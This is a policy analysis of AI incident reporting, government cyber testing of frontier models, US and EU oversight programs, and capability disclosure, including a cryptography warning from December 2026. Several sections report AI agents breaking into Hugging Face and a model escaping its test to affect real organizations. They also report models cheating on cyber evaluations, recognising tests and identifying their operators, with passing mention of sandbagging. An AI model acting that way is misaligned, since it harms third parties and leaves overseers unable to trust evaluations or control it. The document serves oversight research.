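The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act, as amended, defines a serious incident by the harm it causes: a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights (Osborne Clarke, 2026).

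This is a much lower threshold than the one in California's catastrophe rule, because one badly injured person or one seriously damaged business could be enough. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for companies that sign it, including OpenAI. They have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web.

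| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Did it cover the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No, according to Cal OES |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Events that increase the risk of critical harm, including a model's unrequested actions or a critical failure of controls | 72 hours | It would have, according to Wiener |
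| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm of several kinds, or a cybersecurity breach | "Without undue delay", with limits of 5 or 15 days in the code | Yes, according to Bastians and Herbosch |

Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act but warn that future incidents may not be. The Next Web gives one likely reason, which is that the duty to report applies once a company has placed a model on the market, and the model chiefly responsible for the break-in, a research prototype, never reached the market. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement may therefore have mattered a great deal, because OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it owed the AI Office no report if the prototype had acted alone.

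California's SB 53 covers unreleased models, but developers only have to report extreme events unless the deception rule applies. The EU's AI Act requires reports of much less serious harm, but it may not cover a model that is used only inside the company that developed it. If an unreleased model breaks into another company and does modest damage, its developer may not have to report it under either law.

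Events without measurable harm also complicate reporting in Europe. OpenAI filed a report about the German wiki, where nothing had been stolen and nobody had shown concrete damage. The Commission would not say when the report was filed, and neither it nor OpenAI has publicly explained which duty the report was meant to fulfill. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another event, the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

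The AI Office had little power to press the companies in July. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), enforcement began on August 2, which was three weeks after the break-in. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information to AI developers on August 24.

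In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office had requested information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their break-ins because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The companies may still contest the requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also found lawyers divided over the Act's reach.

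### Why harm is a poor signal of capability

If developers have to report only after serious harm, their reports will come late and often contain nothing new. Arnold and Llerena make this point about the state laws. If an AI model killed 50 people or caused $1 billion in damage, officials would hardly need a report to learn of it. A report might still help them identify the model and the cause, but it would come too late for them to prepare for the capability.

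How much harm a model does also depends on factors other than its skill, such as how well its developer has isolated it and how strong its target's defenses are. A mediocre model can therefore do more damage than a very skilled one. Hugging Face noticed the agents and removed them within days, which limited the damage and so made the event less likely to be reportable, although the models were just as capable.

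An example with invented figures shows how much a harm trigger can miss. Suppose a company's models escape their tests ten times, and each escape has a 1% chance of causing enough harm to require a report. The chance that the government receives even one report is 1 − 0.99^10, or a little under 10%. If the company also notices only half of its escapes, the chance falls to about 5%. With any similar numbers, officials would usually hear nothing until the models had escaped many times.

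The deception rule is meant to avoid this problem by covering events that have not yet hurt anyone. But applying it requires knowing how the model behaved, what the test was designed to elicit and how much the risk has grown. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce this information, so the law should not require a company to have it before reporting. In the first few days after July 20, OpenAI probably couldn't have established all three with confidence. A company in that position can honestly conclude that the rule hasn't been triggered yet, which leaves the state without a report from which to form its own view.

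The advantages of a harm trigger are that officials receive few reports and that injuries and deaths are easier to establish than a change in risk. Without it, Cal OES would need more staff and expertise to sort through every strange thing that agents do in training, most of which is probably harmless. The state has to weigh that burden against the benefit of learning about cases such as OpenAI's takeover of July 5, when the models had shown a dangerous ability but had not yet harmed Hugging Face.

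The choice of trigger also affects Cal OES's yearly reports, which will give only anonymous, combined information about critical safety incidents, according to the law's text at Counsel Stack. Because Cal OES decided the Hugging Face break-in was not one, its first report may leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026.

Some dangerous capabilities come to light without an incident. OpenAI learned of GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills from its own tests, and said in August 2026 that it had paused some internal work with the model until it had better security. That was at least as important to a government worried about hacking as the news about Hugging Face, but no incident rule required OpenAI to report it.

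## Government testing of models before release

The July break-in revealed the hacking ability of OpenAI's models through an attack on a real company. A government test can reveal the same kind of ability earlier, on a network that the testers built. It can also show more than a company's report does, because officials choose the tasks and run the model themselves. But officials can test only what a company gives them, and participation in both the American and British programs is voluntary.

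### How a cyber evaluation works

Testers first need access to the model, preferably before customers have it. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI launched the model within about a week of the test.

UK AISI ran the model with its cyber safeguards off, as testers often do. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that results obtained this way do not reflect performance in public use.

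Testers then give the model a cyber range to attack. This is a simulated network of computers and services, built by experts, in which a model can attempt a break-in from start to finish. UK AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate parts for office work, management and research. The network's defenses include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software on the machines that looks for malicious activity.

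In UK AISI's earlier ranges, the testers planted a weak path for the model to find. They planted none in Zero Energy, so the models had to find a way in that the builders didn't know about. Each model started on a single machine connected to the network, without a login for the network. The testers told the model only its goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and gave it no further help.

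A single failed attempt isn't enough to rule out a capability, because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. UK AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview had completed an older range, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. If a model's true success rate is 30%, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have about a 34% chance (0.7^3) of seeing only failures and missing the capability. An attacker who made ten attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

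Testers can also count how many steps of an attack a model completes. The Last Ones has 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Officials tracking these counts could see a model approaching a full break-in before any model managed one.

UK AISI published its Zero Energy results on December 1, 2026:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
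|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. If the runs were independent, this shows with 95% confidence that its success rate on this range is at least 78%, but it does not prove that the model would always succeed.

Officials can use the cost of a run to judge who could afford such an attack. The median run cost $168 in model usage, which almost anyone could afford if they had access to the model without its safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Running the model is also a minor expense for a government. At the median price, all twelve runs would cost about $2,000, far less than five months of work by the people who built the range.

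The testers also examined how the models had succeeded. According to Zorz, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. This behavior suggests that the models could adapt to networks with different defenses, which testers could not infer from a success rate on one range.

Testing with safeguards off can be dangerous. In an earlier UK AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on, as was then standard in its cyber tests. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI published a report on the incident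 on August 4 and no longer enables internet access by default. On October 1, it described further changes to its test security and said some work remained.

### How far the result applies to real networks

Zero Energy differed from a real company's network in several ways, some of which made the attack easier and some harder.

| Condition in the test | Compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| No person or AI system responded to signs of an intrusion | Easier |
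| A set-up error let the models reach protected services directly | Easier |
| The testers had turned off some Windows protections that worked poorly in the simulation | Easier |
| The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward | Easier than a fully updated network |
| There were no real users to make mistakes and no neglected old systems | Probably harder |
| No human expert guided the models | Harder than an attack directed by a skilled person |

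The set-up error, in a router, let the models contact protected internal services from their starting machine. UK AISI had meant them to break into the outer machines first and use those to reach the protected ones, so the test doesn't show that the models could have completed that first stage. Real networks have configuration errors too, so a model that finds and uses one has shown a skill useful to an attacker, though not exactly the one the institute wanted to measure.

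The error weakens the comparison between the models much less, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time. The results are therefore better evidence of a large improvement in attacking ability from OpenAI's older model to its newer ones than of how often any of them would get into a real company.

The lack of active defenders is harder to allow for. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team that could investigate an alert, disconnect a computer or change a stolen password. An attentive team would have plenty of time to do all three during a median run of 15.4 hours. But many organizations have no such team, and those that do may react slowly. Hugging Face, for example, took up to several days to detect the agents that attacked it in July.

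The range was also small and didn't use cloud services. UK AISI notes that the lack of cloud services is unusual, since most organizations now rely on the cloud to manage logins and security. The test doesn't show whether a model that can take over Zero Energy would find a cloud-based network easier or harder.

UK AISI said the results support the company's view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI says a model can reach this threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended real systems, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is close to a direct test of the second ability.

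Only tests on real products can show that a model can exploit unknown flaws in real systems. The security company Irregular ran such tests on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier, Elite. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which suggests that Irregular's labels are only a rough guide to what AI finds difficult. Even so, the results show that a model can take over a simulated network every time and still be unable to break the best-protected real products.

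UK AISI's results led the NCSC to urge organizations to reassess their defenses. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Now that a model wins every time, testers can still use Zero Energy to measure whether later models are faster or cheaper, but no longer whether they can do something harder. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the institute expects to test other companies' models. Until it does, officials can't use this range to tell whether OpenAI's competitors have reached the same level.

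### The American agreements and the executive order

The American program began with Anthropic and OpenAI. The body now known as CAISI announced research and testing agreements with both companies in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. By the end of that year, CAISI and its British counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

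On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let it evaluate models before and after public release. NIST says they also support testing in classified environments, and that evaluators from other parts of government may take part. Classified testing should help officials look for dangers they can't discuss openly with a company. The five companies with agreements include most of the leading American developers, but not Meta.

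President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, added a second program, for models with strong cyber skills. The order allows the government up to 30 days of early access to these models. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Under the order, officials develop classified benchmarks for cyber capability. According to the White House text, the NSA's director decides how well a model must do on them to count as a covered frontier model, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. A developer can work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get access to a covered model after the government does. The government has to protect the developer's secrets,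 including from theft by insiders.

This program covers only cyber skills. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, so officials would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to learn about it.

The order expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that decides which drugs companies may sell. The licensing clause limits only the powers that its part of the order creates. It doesn't repeal other laws that the government could use to block a model.

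### What the White House has disclosed

Officials had 60 days, until August 1, to design the framework for the voluntary program. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contains, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and later sued to enforce the request, as Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains. In September it narrowed the request to four kinds of records:

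- the framework itself
- the terms on which AI companies take part in a related cybersecurity clearinghouse
- the documents that identify the program's trusted partners
- the legal authority for both the framework and the clearinghouse

On October 30, the White House cyber office replied that it had found 30 records (60 pages) and would release none, even in part. The index that came with this reply, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), lists a seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions that protect classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and privileged government communications. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite the September agreement with Protect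 Democracy.

The public therefore knows the framework's title, date and length, along with the general design in the executive order. It doesn't know which companies take part, how many models the NSA has examined, how many passed the threshold, or what officials do when a model passes it.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. If the tasks became public, developers might train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would mean less. Publishing the threshold could also show foreign governments which attacks worry American officials most. These reasons apply much less to the number of companies and models in the program. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the government has tested nearly every powerful American model or hardly any.

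### Export controls and the GPT-5.6 request

On June 12, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two models have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable 5 is for general use and has more safeguards, while Mythos 5 is for selected users. The administration feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards ("jailbreak" them).

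According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the ban also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not easily comply by blocking users in other countries, so it suspended access for everyone. In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on July 1.

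The Commerce Department lifted export controls on Anthropic models after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had also added safeguards. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release so that they could look for weaknesses. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how serious a jailbreak is.

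The ban's effect on Anthropic's employees matters for models that a company never releases. If the government can forbid a company's foreign staff to use a model, it can disrupt internal use as well as sales. But officials can't restrict a model they don't know about, and both of these models were already public.

During the same weeks, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, the German broadcaster DW reports. OpenAI did so. Unlike the order to Anthropic, this was a request, and it came before the model's release.

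### Whether this amounts to licensing

A licensing system requires companies to get permission before they sell a product and penalizes those that don't. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication about national security law, argued that the United States now has such a system for AI models in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had already described the June order as "voluntary in form" and pointed to the large institutional structure behind it.

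The argument rests mainly on how companies are likely to respond to what happened in June. Anthropic lost its two best models for 19 days and got them back after accepting conditions, including a promise to show officials its future models before release. A competitor that saw this would expect trouble if it refused a request to delay a launch, even if no law required it to agree. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to limit GPT-5.6, but it received the request when refusing looked unusually risky. The description is close to literally true for the two Anthropic models, because the export controls did require a license.

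Defenders of the arrangement can reply that no American company needs the government's approval to release a model. The executive order expressly rules out such a requirement and sets no penalty for staying out of the program. The Commerce Department acted against two models because of a specific fear about their safeguards, and it reversed its decision in under three weeks. Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate, since government testers may find a weakness before criminals do and can bring classified knowledge that the company lacks.

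A company can lawfully release a model without showing it to anyone in government, but it still faces pressure to submit it for testing because it can't be confident that the model will stay on sale. In one respect, this arrangement is worse for companies than an ordinary license. A licensing law would normally set out what an applicant has to show, how long officials have to decide and how to appeal, but none of the published documents does this for AI models.

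Anthropic's response to the June ban was mainly about this lack of rules. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be set in law and to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

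Informal pressure gives companies another strong reason to show officials the models they intend to sell, but it may make them more reluctant to mention the models they keep internal.

### Models that arrive late or never

The order's 30 days of early access count back from the date when a company plans to give a model to other trusted partners. A company that plans to keep a model internal has no such date, so the period never begins. It could still offer the model to the NSA or CAISI, but neither program requires this, so both programs could easily miss a model like the research prototype in the Hugging Face break-in.

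Even for a model that a company plans to release, 30 days of government access may cover only part of its time in internal use. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had given officials access 30 days before the announcement of April 7, 2026, they would have had the model from March 8, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using it. That short delay would have been even shorter if Anthropic had counted back from the date its first outside customers got the model. If a company used a model internally for six months before giving it to partners, officials would have to wait about five months.

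Testing by one government can also leave less time for another. In September 2026, the US government asked for its agencies to test models before UK AISI. Two months later, UK AISI still received GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. But if a company launches a model only a few weeks after finishing it, the government that tests second may have to hurry or wait until after the launch. The two governments could avoid some of this by testing together, as they did in 2024 and again in July 2026, when they assessed the cyber skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Joint testing would be harder if the US used classified benchmarks that British testers could not see.

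A company can also submit a model that is weaker than the one it later releases. After UK AISI published its test of Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint, which was the first to complete both ranges UK AISI was using at the time. Officials can reduce this problem by asking for later checkpoints and repeating the main tests whenever a new one is clearly stronger.

### Why a test can understate a model's abilities

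Even when testers have a good copy of the right model, it can score low if they give it too little time or computation. UK AISI has found that standard limits on computation change how capable agents appear and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

Zero Energy shows how large the effect can be. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. At that rate, the $50 run used roughly 22 million. When UK AISI tested some older models on The Last Ones, it limited most attempts to 10 million tokens. With the same limit on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have failed all twelve runs, and officials might have concluded that the network was safe from it, even though an attacker with a few hundred dollars could exceed that limit.

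UK AISI also acknowledges that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could have improved its results on Zero Energy. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. This is a serious omission for a government, because many real attacks are likely to combine an AI model with a person who knows the target.

Tests can also overstate a model's skill if the model cheats by finding the answer to a task without doing it. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the record of what a model did before they trust its score, which takes far more work than counting successes.

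A newer difficulty is that models often suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In April 2026, UK AISI also described an AI agent in one of its isolated environments that had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

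A model that recognizes a test might behave more carefully than it would in real use, or do badly on purpose to hide an ability, though suspecting a test doesn't mean it will do either. Anthropic reported signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its behavior audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for giving little indication of how the model's behavior had changed, or by how much. Without that information, a regulator can't tell how far to discount a reassuring result.

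Test awareness affects some results much more than others. When a model breaks into a network without cheating, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognized the test. UK AISI's main finding about the Astra models therefore doesn't depend on whether they recognized the test. Test awareness matters more when a model fails a task that officials expected it to manage, or when it behaves perfectly in a test of whether it would break rules. Officials could check such results against the company's logs of the model's ordinary work, which has fewer signs of being a test, but they would need access to those logs as well as to the model.

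## Warning the government of a newly found capability

A company may discover its model's most dangerous ability partway through training, months before any government testing ahead of release. If the discovery itself triggers a report, officials don't have to wait for a quarterly deadline, a launch or an accident to learn about it.

In software security, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the public usually hears about it once a repair is ready. Coordinated disclosure of capabilities applies the same sequence to what an AI model can do. It is harder to organize, because a software flaw usually has one maker who can repair it. If a model can break into many kinds of network, thousands of organizations may have to act, and somebody has to decide whom to tell first.

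### The 2024 proposal

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) sets out such a system for the United States, designed after interviews with 66 experts. The system divides the work among finders, a coordinator and defenders.

A finder can be the developer, an evaluator it has hired, an independent researcher or a government tester. Finders report evidence that a model is very good at something that seriously threatens security or public safety. The proposal takes its examples from the definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which lists helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, powerful automated hacking, and evading human control through deception. O'Brien and colleagues suggest adding manipulation of people and a model's ability to operate and copy itself without help.

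Many of the experts complained that such definitions were too vague. A company that isn't sure what it has to report might report everything to avoid liability, which would make the urgent reports harder to find. It might also report too little, if it feared that the law wouldn't protect some reports.

The coordinator, preferably a federal office, collects the reports, judges how serious they are and passes the important ones to defenders. These include the agencies that handle each kind of danger, AI companies, cloud providers and firms that make synthetic DNA, which can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

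O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented case:

1. A developer finds during a training run that its model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator.
2. The coordinator passes the report to CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks.
3. CISA checks the evaluation, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council. The developer tightens security around the model.
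4. Federal agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws in several sectors, so that their owners can repair them.
5. A year later, an adversary of the United States develops a similar model and attacks. The attacks have little effect.

The plan works only while attackers don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it, so the early reports have to stay private. It also needs agencies with enough staff to act on a report. When much the same situation arose with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, CISA was short of staff and at first had no access to the model.

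### What the government has built since

Parts of this system now exist. CAISI and the NSA can act as finders when companies give them models to test. The executive order of June 2, 2026 provided for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which sounds much like the proposed coordinator. But the clearinghouse's terms remain secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a company is supposed to report a model's new abilities to it, or only the software flaws the model has found.

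A list of flaws lets software makers repair those flaws, whereas a report that a model can find such flaws cheaply and in large numbers lets officials anticipate many more and prepare organizations that run unmaintained software. The clearinghouse's name also suggests that it deals only with cybersecurity, so a company that discovered its model could help design a pathogen would probably have to report this elsewhere.

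The NSA now has a Super Intelligence Security Center, which has begun working with CAISI (under its new name) and others to advise organizations on how to prepare for AI-related incidents. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) This advice helps organizations respond to an attack, but it doesn't give a developer an office to call about a newly found capability.

### A proposal with automatic safeguards

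Mehta's July 2026 paper, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that discovering a danger doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. It proposes a two-layer warning system specifically for models that companies use internally.

Layer A adapts the 2024 design. Finders would report dual-use capabilities, signs that a model might escape control, security breaches, and alignment failures such as hidden backdoors. Each report would describe how the company uses and secures the model, and the evidence for the capability. Four standing groups of defenders would cover hacking, biology and chemistry, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. They would be independent of the company that sent the report and agree on their emergency measures in advance.

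Layer B borrows from banking rules, which make banks hold more capital when they take more risk. An AI company would instead have to add safeguards, such as stricter isolation, more testing, outside audits or slower deployment. Three measurements would set the amount. One estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R.

Here C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A model with a C of 10^26, an A of 0.8 and an R of 0.5 has a score of 4 × 10^25. If the company isolates the model so that R falls to 0.01, the score falls to 8 × 10^23, one-fiftieth of the original. Mehta would set a minimum R for very capable models, so that isolation could not reduce the score to almost nothing.

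The next measurement counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with better access. Under the paper's provisional weights, 1,000 hours through an ordinary customer connection count as 200, so they count for less than 300 hours with full access to the model. The last measurement scores how consistently the model behaves well under pressure. A model that recognizes tests and behaves better during them could score higher than it should.

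Mehta would also tighten the requirements for the whole industry when capabilities are rising quickly. Several companies may run into the same problem at once, which reports about single models can miss.

However, the score for potential damage is a poor guide to how dangerous some discoveries are. An isolated model with almost no reach can still find a mathematical weakness in encryption, which becomes dangerous as soon as a person takes the result outside. Layer A would cover such a finding, and under Mehta's proposal a dangerous test result could trigger tighter safeguards immediately, regardless of the other scores. Nobody has tried the system yet, and Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot and exercises.

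### The cryptography warning of December 2026

A discovery of this kind gave the United States its best-known early warning so far. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, working separately, had been testing unreleased models when they found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so an ordinary software patch cannot remove them, and users have to switch to different methods.

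Suitable methods already exist. Governments have been promoting post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies said the new weaknesses do not affect the American standards for it.

In July, Anthropic had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication carried little risk. The weaknesses the companies reported privately were in cryptography that people rely on now.

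The public learned of the discoveries in stages over a confusing week. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published a separate discovery, a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. The attack had no practical effect on today's systems. Anthropic had first shown the work to outside cryptographers and the US government, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

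On Wednesday, December 2, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, saying AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office (ONCD) issued a calmer *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, which said the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". That night eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, also called for a quick switch. The chief executive of Cloudflare, one of the eight, wrote that "we were briefed on something", in a post quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). At least one large defender had therefore heard something before the full announcement.

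Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, confirmed to journalists on Thursday that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to use it. He would not name the algorithms, and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

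Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves on Saturday. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes that day's statements as an attempt to calm fears after mixed messages had left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was.

Anthropic and OpenAI still have not said which algorithms are weak, how the models found the weaknesses, or exactly when. They say only that they made the discoveries "in recent months" and reported them "promptly", so outsiders cannot check how long the government had to prepare or whether one company reported much sooner than the other.

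No known law required them to warn anyone. Finding a weakness in a test is not a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. The finding might eventually have appeared in the law's confidential summaries, but those go only to California. Similar laws in New York and Illinois had not taken effect, and the EU's incident rules cover harm and security breaches, not discoveries. At the federal level, Mehta notes that neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can demand AI incident reports. The June order's testing program is voluntary. A private contract or classified agreement could still impose a duty to warn that the public can't see.

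Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton connected the companies' conduct with the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The case shows that companies will sometimes report a serious discovery when no law requires it. It is weak evidence of how often they do, because any discovery a company kept secret would not appear in the record. This discovery was also fairly easy to report, since the fault lay in old mathematics and not in the company's own product.

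### How much time a warning buys

An early warning is useful until attackers get a similar capability. By Epoch AI's estimate of October 2026, downloadable models take six to seven months (about 26 to 30 weeks) to catch up with the best closed ones in cyber skills. If the lag starts when the closed model comes out, the warning time is

W = I + L − D,

where I is the time from the start of internal use to release, L is the lag, and D is the delay before the warning reaches the people who have to act.

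| Internal use before release | Warning on the first day | Warning after five weeks | No warning until release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks, as with Mythos Preview | 32–36 weeks | 27–31 weeks | 26–30 weeks |
| 3 months | 39–43 weeks | 34–38 weeks | 26–30 weeks |
| 6 months | 52–56 weeks | 47–51 weeks | 26–30 weeks |

For a model like Mythos, warning the government on the first day adds only about a fifth to the time defenders would have had without it. The year O'Brien and colleagues assume in their example is realistic only for a model that stays inside the company for about six months.

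Delays inside the government can use up more time than an early warning saves. CISA got full access to Mythos around the start of June, about 14 weeks after Anthropic's staff began using it, which left 18 to 22 of the original 32 to 36 weeks. An agency that first heard of the model the day it was announced, but could use it immediately, would have had more time.

These are rough figures, and the real time could be much shorter. A thief could copy the model, a user could get around its safeguards, or a foreign company could make the same discovery without publishing its model. Anthropic and OpenAI independently found cryptographic weaknesses, which suggests that others could too. Epoch AI's estimate is for hacking, so it may not hold for research mathematics.

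Six months is long enough to repair many ordinary software flaws, especially when the maker is still in business and updates install automatically. That timeline is much tighter for a hospital or water company with old equipment. In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

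Replacing cryptography usually takes longer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the most critical ones sooner. If they need until the end of June, they will finish almost 30 weeks after their announcement. That is about as long as the whole open-weight lag, even though both companies are rich and know exactly what the problem is. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, about 212 weeks after the announcement, and a warning of 32 to 36 weeks covers around a sixth of that time. An American order from June 2026 gives agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems.

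Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people with automatic updates would get it without doing anything. For American systems that can't switch to it yet, the NSA suggests temporary measures, such as longer keys for RSA, an older encryption method.

A new encryption method protects only the messages people send after they adopt it. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, so every week of delay adds to the material that an attacker may one day read. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or made a program, are less urgent in this respect because an attacker who learns to forge them next year can't use that skill to unlock last year's messages. The June order reflects this difference by requiring important systems to replace the methods for agreeing on secret keys by 2030,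 but allowing until 2031 for signatures.

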